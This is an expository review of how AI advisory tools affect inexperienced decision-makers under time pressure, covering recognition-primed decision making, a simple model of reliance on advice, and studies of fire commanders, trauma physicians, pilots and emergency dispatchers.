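# AI advice for junior decision-makers at the moment of decision

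## How advice can help an inexperienced decision-maker, and how it can fail

An advisory system is software that informs, warns or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. Hospitals, emergency services, armies and businesses give such systems to staff who must decide quickly, including those new to the work. These organizations hope the software can supply some of the judgment that a senior colleague would offer if present.

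In *Strategies of Decision Making*, Klein (1989) complained to US Army officers that 25 years of theory had produced decision aids that nobody used. Officers had to list options, weight criteria and score every option on every criterion, which took longer than the situation allowed. Today's systems are faster and draw on far more information. Yet in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, Greengrass (2026) points out that a strong model does not necessarily improve the decisions of the doctors who use it. He cites randomised studies that show this, even though clinical AI increasingly matches or beats clinicians on some diagnostic benchmarks. A good deal depends on who receives the advice and when.

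A junior decision-maker is a person with authority to decide but little experience of the kind of decision at hand. One example is a doctor who qualified four months ago and is alone on a surgical ward at three in the morning. A nurse calls her to a man of 78, two days after a hip operation, who has become drowsy and is breathing fast. His blood pressure is a little low. She can order tests, start treatment or wake the consultant at home, and the choice is hers. The term doesn't depend on rank, so a hip surgeon with twenty years' experience who suddenly had to manage a difficult birth would also be a junior decision-maker.

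The point of action is when and where she makes the decision and carries it out, which here is at the bedside within the next few minutes. Ross, Shafer and Klein (2006), in *Professional Judgments and "Naturalistic Decision Making"*, list features that distinguish such decisions from laboratory ones, including ill-structured problems, shifting goals, time stress and high stakes. They also list feedback loops, which here means that whatever she does will change the patient, and so change the next decision. Advice that would be excellent at the morning ward round may be useless here, because she has to find, read and judge it while the patient gets worse.

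### How experienced people decide quickly

The best-known account of how experienced people handle such moments comes from a study of firefighters. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 firefighters about non-routine incidents. The firefighters had an average of 23 years' service, and most had commanded at the incidents they described. Their accounts yielded 156 points at which more than one course of action was open. In over 80% of these cases, commanders recognised the kind of situation they were in and knew the usual response. They compared options in fewer than 12%, although the team had initially expected them to narrow the choice to two options and weigh those, as Kahneman and Klein (2009) recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. Excluding one pumping-station fire that burned for a week, commanders made 116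 of 134 decisions in under a minute, and they did not feel that they had been deciding anything.

Gary Klein, a research psychologist, and his colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model from these interviews. Klein (2008) lays out its steps, which are easiest to follow if we imagine an experienced doctor at the same bedside.

The senior doctor first notices cues such as the patient's breathing, drowsiness and blood pressure, along with smaller ones such as the colour and warmth of the hands. Together they match a pattern the doctor has seen many times, that of sepsis, in which the body reacts so violently to an infection that organs begin to fail. Having recognised the type of situation, the doctor knows which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are realistic and which action is typical. If this is sepsis, the blood pressure will probably keep falling. The goal is to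 keep blood reaching the organs, and the typical action is to take blood samples, give antibiotics and run fluid into a vein.

The doctor then tests that action by imagining carrying it out on this patient. The patient's notes record a weak heart, so the doctor sees that the usual volume of fluid could end up in the patient's lungs. The doctor changes the plan to a smaller volume and a check of the chest before giving more. If the changed plan passes the same test, the doctor acts. If no change would make it work, the doctor imagines the next most typical action. The doctor never compares two plans side by side. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, which means taking the first option that works instead of looking for the best.

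One rescue in the 1988 study shows how quickly the sequence can happen and that it can go wrong. A commander found a semi-conscious woman dangling face down from the supports of a sign on a highway overpass. He considered the standard harness, pictured his crew turning her over to fasten it, and rejected it. He rejected a second type of strap for the same reason, failed to think of a simple way to adapt it, and chose the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. This took less than a minute. The belt was too big and she slipped through it, luckily into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. He realized only afterwards that a plain rope would have worked.

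In the model, the decision-maker also reassesses what kind of situation this is when events contradict expectations. Another officer in the study directed water at what looked like the seat of a house fire, but it had less effect than it should have. He noticed that the house was growing very hot and strangely quiet, and ordered his crew out. Within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues attributed it to the mismatch between what he observed and how a fire of that type should have behaved.

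In these interviews, the officers spoke from memory, and the researchers often had to infer what the alternatives had been and did not formally check that two coders would classify an incident alike. But Kahneman and Klein cite replications of the model in military command and on offshore oil installations, and supporting tests with chess players, whose first idea for a move was much better than chance. Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition, which makes his agreement with Klein on its limits somewhat more persuasive. Both hold that a quick judgment is likely to be sound when the environment is regular enough to predict and the person has had the opportunity to learn its regularities. They also agree that a person's confidence in a judgment is a poor guide to whether it is sound.

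### What a novice cannot yet do

Klein reported that in non-routine incidents, experienced people made roughly 50 to 80% of their decisions by recognition, while for novices the rate could drop to 40%. When experts did deliberate, they considered what was going on, whereas novices considered which response to pick. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, later examined 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. Inexperienced people failed to see problems, and they misjudged how urgent a situation was and whether a plan could work.

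A junior doctor can read the monitor as well as a senior one, but she may not know what else to look at. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could spot a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not explain how. Researchers took them through particular cases to identify the cues they were using. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then turned the cues into a training programme for new nurses. This is encouraging for people who design advice, because it suggests that novices can sometimes be taught to notice cues that experts use without being aware of them.

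She also has few patterns to match the cues against. Sepsis, a clot in the lungs, hidden bleeding and too much morphine may all seem about equally likely to her, and without a firm idea of the cause, she has no expectations that events could contradict. She might do better on the typical action, since her hospital surely has a protocol for sepsis, but a protocol only helps someone who can tell when it applies. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is a sound rule, but a firefighter has to recognise the spongy feel of a failing roof, and Klein and colleagues remark that all roofs can feel spongy to inexperienced personnel. They looked for context-free rules that a complete novice could safely apply, and found none.

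The mental test is probably the hardest step, because she can't imagine how a treatment might go wrong unless she knows how such treatments fail. She may have read an hour ago that the patient has a weak heart, yet not realize that the bag of fluid in her hand could overload it.

Klein recommended that people without an experience base use the slow method of deliberately comparing options, and he warned of the risk in letting them "shoot from the hip." But there is very little time for this at the point of action. An advisory system is appealing because it could in principle give an inexperienced decision-maker the missing cue, the name of the situation, or the action itself. If it gives her only the action, her one defence against a mistake is to test that action mentally, which is the step she is least equipped to perform.

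### Four forms of advice

The most modest form of advice is a display of information. A screen might put twelve hours of pulse, breathing and blood pressure on a single chart, with the heart condition from the notes beside it. The decision-maker can look at the chart in a few seconds, but she still has to work out what it means, which may take much longer. In a 1989 article, Klein called for displays that make it easier to size up a situation and find the flaws in a plan, but he had proficient operators in mind, and a novice can fail to recognise anything in a good chart.

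An alert is advice that appears unasked when the system detects a possible problem. Its great advantage is that a junior clinician need not have thought to look for the problem. But she can't control when an alert appears, so it interrupts whatever she is doing, and every false one takes attention she needs elsewhere. The absence of an alert can also mislead her, especially on a busy night shift. Greengrass insists that nobody should treat a missing alert as evidence that a diagnosis is absent.

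A recommendation gives an inexperienced doctor a specific action or answer, such as "treat for sepsis now", that she may struggle to reach alone. She can read it in seconds and act on it almost as fast. To check it properly, she would have to assess the patient herself and imagine how the treatment would go. That takes about as long as deciding unaided, so people under pressure will tend to skip it. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommended an answer with one that only supplied analysis and one that played devil's advocate. Users of the recommending AI ignored less of its good advice but followed more of its bad advice. The devil's advocate had the reverse effect. Plain analysis reduced both kinds of mistake, but only when the AI was performing poorly.

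The remaining form is dialogue, in which she asks questions in ordinary words and a system answers. Today the system is usually a large language model, an AI model trained on text to interpret and produce language. Dialogue lets her ask what else it could be, or why one drug and not another, as she would ask a colleague. It is also the most demanding form, because she has to type, read and follow up. The answer is limited by what she asks, and if she does not realise that the weak heart matters, she will not mention it.

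Fluent text can also make wrong advice more convincing. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, warns military commanders that language models can present false information with confidence and fabricate justifications for it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which people given long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without examining them closely. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a dashboard with a language-model dialogue in industrial tasks, cites research linking excessive reliance to harder tasks and more elaborate explanations. Language models can also be used without a conversation, as in Nairobi, where one checks each visit that clinical officers record.

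### Relying too much and relying too little

Suppose the screen recommends treating for sepsis. If the recommendation is wrong and she follows it, that is over-reliance. If it is right and she rejects or ignores it, that is under-reliance. Both terms describe what she does, whereas trust describes her attitude, and her actions may not match her attitude. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides to follow the adviser's recommendation. Similarly, she might follow a system she thinks little of because there is nobody else to ask.

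Automation bias is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. Greengrass distinguishes two kinds of error it can cause. In an error of commission, the junior decision-maker acts on a wrong prompt, as when she rightly suspected a clot in the lungs but dropped the idea when the screen showed sepsis. In an error of omission, she fails to act because no prompt came. Automation bias is a common cause of over-reliance, but the terms are not interchangeable, since she could check a recommendation carefully and still follow wrong advice.

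The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when the advice is reliable. A junior doctor may dismiss advice on a screen that she would have accepted from the consultant by telephone. Ideally, she would have calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the reliability of the advice. She would rely on the system for the infections it handles well and be more cautious when the patient is unlike those in its training data.

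A decision that matches the advice doesn't show that the person relied on it. She may have believed it was sepsis before she saw the screen's result. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes this objection to studies that only count agreement. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer, show the advice, and ask again. This lets them compute the switch fraction, which is how often people abandon their first answer for the adviser's, or the "weight of advice", which is how far a numerical estimate moves towards the advice. Schemmer and colleagues keep only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree. They record how often people who began wrong accept correct advice, and how often people who began right reject incorrect advice.

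In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) make the fair objection that many real jobs have no separate decision before the advice appears, and that asking for one may anchor people to it. Our junior doctor would probably open the chart and find the recommendation already there. Rates from experiments that ask for a decision before and after the advice may therefore not carry over exactly to such jobs.

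### A simple model of the gain

Those two rates are still enough to build a small model of when advice helps. Let *h* be the user's own accuracy and *a* the adviser's accuracy. Let *p* be the chance that a wrong user accepts right advice, and *q* the chance that a right user accepts wrong advice. The decision is yes-or-no (treat for sepsis now, or don't), the user keeps any answer the adviser agrees with, and for now the user's and adviser's errors are independent.

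Advice can then alter the outcome in only two situations. The user is wrong and the adviser right in a share (1 − *h*)*a* of cases, and *p* of these become right. The user is right and the adviser wrong in a share *h*(1 − *a*), and *q* of these become wrong. Subtracting the harm from the benefit gives

**gain in accuracy = (1 − *h*)*ap* − *h*(1 − *a*)*q***

*p* corresponds to what Schemmer and colleagues call relative AI reliance, and 1 − *q* to their relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) expresses both as fractions of the cases in which the person and the system disagree. The values below are illustrative and don't come from a study.

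| Case | *h* | *a* | *p* | *q* | Gain | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, good adviser | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.209 | 0.809 |
| Expert, good adviser | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.002 | 0.902 |
| Novice, poor adviser | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.050 | 0.550 |

Suppose a novice makes decisions for 1,000 patients and, without advice, gets 600 right. The adviser is right about 340 of the 400 she gets wrong, and she accepts the correction for 272 of them. It is wrong about 90 of the 600 she had right, and she follows it on 63 of those. With advice, she makes 209 more correct decisions, even though she accepts wrong advice 70% of the time, because the adviser is wrong much less often than she is.

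The expert gains almost nothing from the same system because there are few mistakes to correct, and the corrections barely outnumber the new errors. Given these values of *p* and *q*, the adviser has to be right more than about 84% of the time to help the expert at all, compared with about 57% for the novice. This is the main reason to expect advice to help junior people most. It is also a reason to worry about them, because with an adviser that is right only half the time, the novice loses 50 patients in 1,000, and she is the person least able to notice that the adviser is poor.

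In the first row of the table, the novice reaches 0.809 with advice, but the adviser alone would have scored 0.85, so she would have done better by copying it every time. When she departs from the advice, she avoids its errors for 27 patients but rejects 68 of its right answers. Schoeffer and colleagues use the word "complementarity" only for cases in which the person's involvement improves on the system alone, and here her involvement lowers the score. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if nobody can detect an adviser's errors, people should always follow an adviser who is better on average. They argue for using judgment because systematic errors have a pattern that people might learn to see. A novice who accepted all the right advice and none of the wrong would reach 0.94.

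The important quantity is therefore the difference between *p* and *q*. A redesign that only makes people more compliant raises both, while one that helps them tell good advice from bad widens the difference. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) divides losses along these lines, into those from following advice too often or too seldom and those from failing to distinguish good advice from bad. The overall rate at which people follow advice does not show how well they make that distinction. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person follows it in 7. That person could get anywhere from 4 to 10 answers right, depending on which 7 cases they are.

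On the whole, explanations have not widened the gap between *p* and *q* as they were supposed to. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes from many experiments that explanations rarely make a person and an AI together better than either alone. A recent experiment shows how an average can make explanations look more useful than they are. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in the other. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. They had become slightly more willing to follow advice, but no better at spotting errors. The result also suggests that a *q* well above one half is plausible.

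Such figures are only a rough guide to decisions on a hospital ward at night. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, 20 of which used novices, but the tasks came mostly from education, business and leisure. Few of the participants can have felt the pressure of being the only doctor on the floor, and CSET says stressful situations are when users most need to watch for automation bias.

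### When user and adviser make the same mistakes

Independence is the most doubtful assumption in the model. The doctor and the software may have learned from the same guidelines, and if the software has only what she types, it will miss whatever she missed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines the related possibility that a bias in the AI interacts with people's habit of neglecting how common a condition is.

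In the extreme case, the novice's accuracy is still 0.60 and the good adviser's is still 0.85, but all 150 of the adviser's errors fall among the 400 patients she already gets wrong. The advice can then never lead her to abandon a right answer, but it can correct only 250 of her mistakes instead of 340. The gain falls only slightly, from 0.209 to 0.200. More generally, extra overlap between their errors reduces the gain in proportion to *p* − *q*, so the loss is small for someone who accepts good and bad advice almost equally often and large for someone who can tell them apart. The best attainable accuracy drops from 0.94 to 0.85, because there are no longer any adviser errors that she could catch.

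Agreement also becomes less informative as their errors overlap. When she and the system give the same answer, they are right about 89% of the time if their errors are independent but only 80% if their errors overlap fully, and she will feel reassured either way.

### What repeated advice does to skill

The model treats *h* as a constant, which is reasonable over one night but not over a career. Deskilling, the loss of a skill a person already had, mainly threatens experts. A junior doctor has less skill to lose and more still to learn, so she is more exposed to two other risks. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because the system does the work through which people learn it. Mis-skilling is learning a wrong habit or belief from faulty advice. For example, if the system kept labelling drowsy patients septic, she might come to see them that way herself.

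Greengrass explains all three through illness scripts, the mental pictures of typical diseases that clinicians build up from cases, which serve much the same purpose as the patterns in Klein's model. A doctor forms a script by telling one condition from another. If the software does this instead, the script may never form. Greengrass suspects that the risk is greatest with ambiguous patients, because doctors get the most help with them. This hypothesis comes from a paper that proposes a design framework, and it has not been properly tested. It is consistent with research on learning showing that conditions that make practice more effortful can also make its results last.

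In the model, such a loss could go unnoticed. Suppose two doctors have each worked nights with the good adviser for a year. One has learned from her cases and now has an *h* of 0.80, while the other is still at 0.60. If both respond to advice as the novice did, their accuracy with the system running is 0.852 and 0.809. A busy department could easily overlook that gap of about four points, but it would widen to twenty points if the system went down.

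## Fire commanders and trauma team leaders: showing information or recommending an action

Several researchers have recently argued that advisory systems should help people weigh evidence instead of recommending actions. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, made an influential version of this argument in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". He held that recommendations take control away from decision-makers and don't fit the way people reason. Showing only information also removes the risk that people will follow a wrong recommendation, but a junior decision-maker may have good information and still not know what to do. Experiments with fire commanders, trauma doctors and airline pilots help to show which of these problems matters more, and for whom.

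### Fire commanders with simpler displays

Perry, Wiggins and colleagues (2012), in *Can reduced processing decision support interfaces improve the decision-making*, asked experienced and less experienced fireground commanders to use a computer display to pick the best entry point for rescuing a victim from a simulated burning building. The software, which long predates today's AI, showed features of the scene and left the choice to the commander.

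Perry's doctoral thesis, *A reduced processing approach to decision support* (2010), describes three versions of the display. The "Analytical" version required the most mental work to reach a decision, the "Quasi-analytical" version less, and the "Intuitive" version the least. Perry first identified the features that expert commanders use in such decisions, then built the displays from them. The theory was that a simpler display would take up less working memory, so inexperienced commanders could decide faster and more accurately.

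Perry, Wiggins and colleagues (2009), in *Reduced processing decision support for competent firefighters*, reported that the simplified displays cut decision time. The displays also changed how people searched. With the full display, less expert firefighters opened more items than experts did and went back to them more often, according to *Decision support for competent and expert firefighters* (2009), by the same team. With the simplified displays, the two groups looked at similar amounts of information, returned to it about equally often and went through it in a similar pattern.

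But the less-experienced commanders' choices were no more accurate, and the experienced commanders did better than them with every version of the display. Perry and colleagues concluded that a simplified display helps less-experienced people only if they understand how much each feature matters. Their 2009 results had suggested that experienced commanders picked more relevant features. For example, two commanders might each open five items in much the same order, but only one might open the item that rules out the back door. In terms of the recognition-primed decision model, the less-experienced commanders could see the cues but did not know which ones identified the situation.

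The team then tested whether a display could make up for this. In *The application of reduced-processing decision support systems* (2013), they varied how much information novices could see, how much control they had over it, and whether they had been trained. Even trained novices became more accurate only when the display restricted them to the most critical cues. According to Perry's thesis, the training included feedback, so the combination that worked was practice with feedback and a short list of cues that someone else had chosen.

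This result is encouraging, but the display is less neutral than it looks. Deciding which cues matter is a large part of an expert's judgment, and the designers had already done this for a scenario they knew. A novice at a real fire could not tell whether the display omitted the one cue that mattered in that building.

### A trauma display with and without recommendations

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared information with recommendations more directly. The researchers worked with Children's National Hospital in Washington, where teams treat about 600 badly injured children a year in the emergency department's resuscitation rooms. Each team is led by an emergency physician and a surgeon still in training, who is a senior resident or a fellow (a doctor at a later stage of specialist training). The two leaders typically stand at the foot of the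 bed, listen to reports from the ambulance crew and the doctor examining the child, and decide which life-saving interventions the child needs. The researchers built a tool for two of these decisions: whether to transfuse blood and whether the child needs an operation or other procedure for a brain injury.

They first surveyed doctors about what such a tool should show. Of the 19 who answered, 17 wanted it to recommend interventions. Fifteen wanted the probability that the patient would need the intervention, and the same number wanted to see the patient data behind the advice. Only three asked for information about the model's performance, which is odd, because it is hard to know how far to trust advice without some idea of how often it is wrong. The team then showed sketches of possible displays to nine emergency physicians, who wanted abnormal findings highlighted, changes over time made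 visible and everything else kept short. They liked clear advice. One said that "medium risk" would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending the intervention. The physicians also wanted to be free to disagree, and worried about the legal consequences if a record showed that they had overruled the machine. Almost all the doctors consulted were senior, with 14 or 15 years' experience on average, so the design mostly reflects what experienced people want.

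The finished tool had two versions. One collected the child's vital signs and relevant injuries on a single screen as people reported them, and marked changes in colour. The other did the same and, once the report was complete, added a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two interventions.

Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems tried both in an online experiment. Each worked through 12 simulated cases, based on real patients and selected because the decision was close. A voice read out the ambulance report and examination findings for about a minute and a half, and participants had until 30 seconds after it finished to choose. They had no AI support in three cases, the information display in three, and information with recommendations in six. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. Each participant was due to receive 12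 recommendations, nine right and three wrong. The researchers warned participants that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

Without support, participants gave the right answer about 56% of the time. With both information and recommendations, they were right about two-thirds of the time, and the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Information alone raised the odds by a factor of 1.26, but the interval ran from 0.79 to 1.98, so this could easily be due to chance. Neither kind of support slowed people down. The direct comparison between the two kinds of support was also inconclusive (1.44, with an interval from 0.96 to 2.14), so the experiment shows that information and recommendations together work better than no support, but not that adding recommendations works better than information alone.

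Some of the benefit credited to recommendations must have come from something else, quite possibly chance. Both versions of the tool showed the same thing until the voice finished. Yet of the answers that participants settled on before then and never changed, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with information only. Part of this gap arises because the early group excludes people who later corrected a wrong answer, but that effect is too small to explain all of it.

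#### What the doctors did with right and wrong advice

Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with a correct recommendation and decisions with an incorrect one. This doesn't show that the doctors were immune to bad advice, because in 134 of the 408 decisions they had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the remaining cases, they were right 65% of the time when the advice was right (132 of 203) and 51% when it was wrong (36 of 71). This gap is hard to interpret because the researchers had placed all the wrong recommendations on borderline decisions, which were harder anyway.

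The changes of mind are more informative. Participants who already had a wrong answer switched to the right one in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation appeared. When an incorrect recommendation appeared, participants who already had the right answer abandoned it in only 2 of 31 cases. In terms of the earlier model, *p* (accepting right advice when wrong) was about 0.23 and *q* (accepting wrong advice when right) was about 0.06. The counts are small, but they suggest that the doctors could tell good advice from bad to some extent and were very reluctant to take either. Under-reliance led to more wrong answers than over-reliance did. The simulated system was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by waiting for its recommendation and copying it.

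Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, usually to check a decision they had already made. One senior emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think, but a senior surgeon found such conflicts "discomfiting". Another emergency physician changed some answers without being sure that the changes were improvements. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations, some because they thought them too crude for such decisions and others because they knew nothing about how the system had been trained.

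Few of them had similar doubts about the information display, which one resident called "pretty objective". Another resident pointed out that it could emphasise the wrong finding or draw attention away from something nobody had reported. This is a weakness because the display did not show which findings were still missing. If doctors question recommendations but trust a summary, they may find a misleading summary harder to catch than a bad recommendation.

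#### Whether experience mattered

Twenty-two of the 35 participants were still in training. Being in training made no significant difference to accuracy (*p*-value 0.15) or speed. But this comparison pools the cases with and without AI, so it doesn't show whether trainees gained more from the advice than senior doctors did. The trainees also weren't complete beginners. The residents averaged about four years' experience, and everyone had completed the standard course in trauma life support.

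The online experiment recorded a reluctance to follow advice, but no senior colleague or child patient was present, so that reluctance may not carry over to a resident leading a real resuscitation. The best evidence of a difference is one surgical resident's comment that, with a real patient, "I may be more afraid to go against what the AI says," on the assumption that the system had learned from the best standard of care. Another resident thought that overruling it would be hard but possible, since doctors already learn to disagree with test results.

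### Pilots choosing where to land

When a flight can't reach its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport to divert to. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) studied this decision with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had a median of 2,500 flight hours but a median of only 1.5 diversions, and at least a quarter had never made one. So they were expert at flying but nearly new to this decision, although their airlines had drilled them in a step-by-step method for making it.

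Each pilot used one of four versions of a tablet tool that listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and the fuel that would be left on arrival. The simplest version showed only the plain table. A second version recommended up to three airports when an emergency occurred, and used yellow and red to mark where an airport fell short. A third version gave what the researchers call continuous support. It displayed the table with coloured warnings throughout the flight, but no recommendations, so that pilots could keep a fallback plan in mind before anything went wrong. The fourth version combined continuous support with recommendations. The coloured warnings and recommendations came from a scoring formula that the researchers had tuned by hand, so this tool too was a stand-in for a trained AI model.

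Continuous support is meant to let pilots reason forwards, from the situation to a choice. Zhang and colleagues suspected that a recommendation on its own makes people reason backwards, starting from the suggested airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it.

Every pilot faced an engine failure after take-off from Geneva, a passenger's heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport an hour before landing. The Hamburg scenario was designed to catch over-reliance on the tool. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without accounting for traffic, although all the other flights bound for Hamburg would be heading there too. The researchers counted pilots as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering this.

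| Version | What it added to the plain table | Chose Hanover | Time saved after engine failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table | nothing | 1 of 8 | (baseline) |
| Recommendations | coloured warnings and recommended airports, in an emergency | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | coloured warnings throughout the flight | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | coloured warnings throughout, and recommendations in an emergency | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

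Recommendations alone clearly led pilots to a poor choice, Hanover. Six of the eight pilots who received them chose it, compared with one of eight who saw the plain table, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. For the other two versions, the increase over the plain table was not statistically significant. But the difference between six pilots with recommendations and four with continuous support could also easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that continuous support is safer. These results come from one scenario with eight pilots per version.

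Four pilots chose Hanover even though the tool gave them no recommendation. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet, and the tool marked this in red. Pilots with the plain table saw the same fact and either dismissed it in a few words or didn't mention it. Pilots who saw it in red said they knew it didn't matter but still found it hard to ignore, and one admitted looking at Hanover for that reason. Colouring that one fact had made Berlin look like a worse choice.

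Pilots also decided no faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support in any scenario. Those who saw a recommendation for the first time in an emergency had to stop and verify it, which used up the time it saved. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three enhanced versions than with the plain table, though the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone. The combined version did best when the passenger fell ill. Many pilots in that group had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the tool then recommended it. They decided about 80 seconds sooner than pilots who had recommendations alone, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

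This advantage depended on the pilots having prepared for the emergency that occurred. The engine failure took several minutes to handle, and by then the aircraft had moved and the old plan was out of date. When Hamburg closed, the pilots had plenty of time, but they had been preparing for something that would force them to land quickly. Continuous support is therefore best suited to work in which people can watch a situation develop. A clinician who first meets a patient who is already collapsing has had no chance to prepare this way.

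Thirty of the 32 pilots said the most useful feature was having all the facts in one place, which even the plain table gave them. They split over recommendations, with 17 in favour and 11 against.

### Is information alone safer?

The pilots' results suggest that tools that show information should not all be treated alike. Pilots who had to interpret a plain table themselves made the fewest bad choices. The coloured table interpreted the facts for them, and half of those who used it went to Hanover. The trauma display also interpreted the facts, by marking abnormal values, as did the restricted display that finally helped the novice firefighters. Each of these tools passes on someone's judgment about what matters, and users can rely too much on that judgment even when they see no recommendation.

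An older experiment provides the best support for withholding recommendations when a system may be wrong. In Sarter and Schroeder (2001), *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew simulated approaches during which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which reported on the icing, and nine had a command display, which showed them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays are the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The finding about unfamiliar icing matters for novices, because most situations are unfamiliar to them. But that finding applies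 to wrong information as well as wrong commands, and all the participants were pilots who knew how to act on a status report.

Experiments with members of the public have given less clear results. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge, in word puzzles, whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some participants saw recommendations from GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, with the accuracy fixed at 70%. Others could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation, and a control group had no help. Accuracy was about the same in every group, but the groups differed in how much evidence people required before they said yes. The researchers measured this with a standard formula, *c* = −½[Z(*H*) + Z(*F*)], where *H* is the share of real themes a person detects, *F* is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each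 share into a position on the normal curve. A lower *c* means that the person needs less evidence.

Recommendations lowered *c* by between 0.19 and 0.34, while exploring the evidence left it roughly the same as in the control group. For example, a cautious person with a *c* of 1.16 might detect 25% of the real themes and accept 5% of the false ones. If *c* fell by 0.34 and the person's ability to tell the two apart stayed the same, they would detect about 37% and accept about 10%. Benk and Miller regard this shift as a hidden bias, and it is worrying in their example of a forensic analyst who might accuse the wrong suspect. But a trauma leader deciding whether a child is bleeding internally might need a lower threshold. Participants who knew more about this type of puzzle were no less affected, although they were still lay people. Evidence without a recommendation also took much longer to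 use, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle against 28.9, and few people at the point of action have that extra time.

Miller's proposal has had mixed results elsewhere too. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that people given evidence instead of recommendations made no better decisions and little use of the evidence. It also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues from the same year in which evidence improved decisions without taking more time. Whether people engage with the evidence seems to depend on the task and the design.

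There is a reasonably good case for showing experienced professionals information rather than recommending an action. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied 25 expert physicians as they planned sepsis treatment using eight kinds of AI information, ranging from unusual features of the case to recommended plans. They note that recommendation systems tend to be most accurate in straightforward cases, where experts need them least, and often provide a second opinion after the expert has formed a judgment. In their account, information is valuable if it advances the doctor's thinking, for example by resolving a contradiction or raising an alternative. But it can only do this if the doctor already has a line of thought.

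*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American ambulance clinicians, draws on earlier research to argue that novices struggle because they have few patterns to recognise and can't keep track of the whole situation under stress. The firefighting experiments fit this explanation. Information did not appear to harm the less-experienced commanders, but it improved their choices only when someone else had selected the cues. Zhang and colleagues think their light form of support suited pilots because pilots already know what to look for, and that less expert users may need stronger support from the AI.

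A display that leaves a novice's accuracy unchanged is safe only in that it adds no new errors. In the earlier example of a novice with 1,000 patients, the good adviser led her into 63 new mistakes and corrected 272 old ones. With only a display she could not interpret, she would have avoided the 63 new mistakes but still made the 272 old ones. The display is the better choice if the adviser is poor or if she can learn to read the display. Mastrianni and colleagues mention an experiment in which people making decisions about nutrition learned from AI explanations shown without a recommendation, but learned nothing when a recommendation followed their own decision. An employer with many trainees might reasonably accept somewhat less accuracy now so that they learn, provided a senior colleague is there to catch the mistakes.

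Information and recommendations also both have to arrive in time. In about half of all decisions in the trauma experiment, participants gave their first answer before hearing any findings from the patient's examination, and they changed their answers only 11% of the time. A system in a real resuscitation room gets its information no earlier than the team does. If it gives advice only once it has all the information, many users will already have decided, but earlier advice will be wrong more often.

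## Emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen: accurate alerts that changed little

Software can analyse an emergency call and advise the dispatcher while they are still working out what is wrong. Copenhagen's emergency medical service tested such software in 2018 and 2019 on calls about cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Survival depends heavily on someone nearby starting chest compressions (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) before the ambulance arrives, and many callers need the dispatcher to tell them to do it. But the dispatcher can't see the patient and has to recognise the arrest from what a frightened caller says. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review, reports that up to a quarter of arrests go unrecognised in the initial call.

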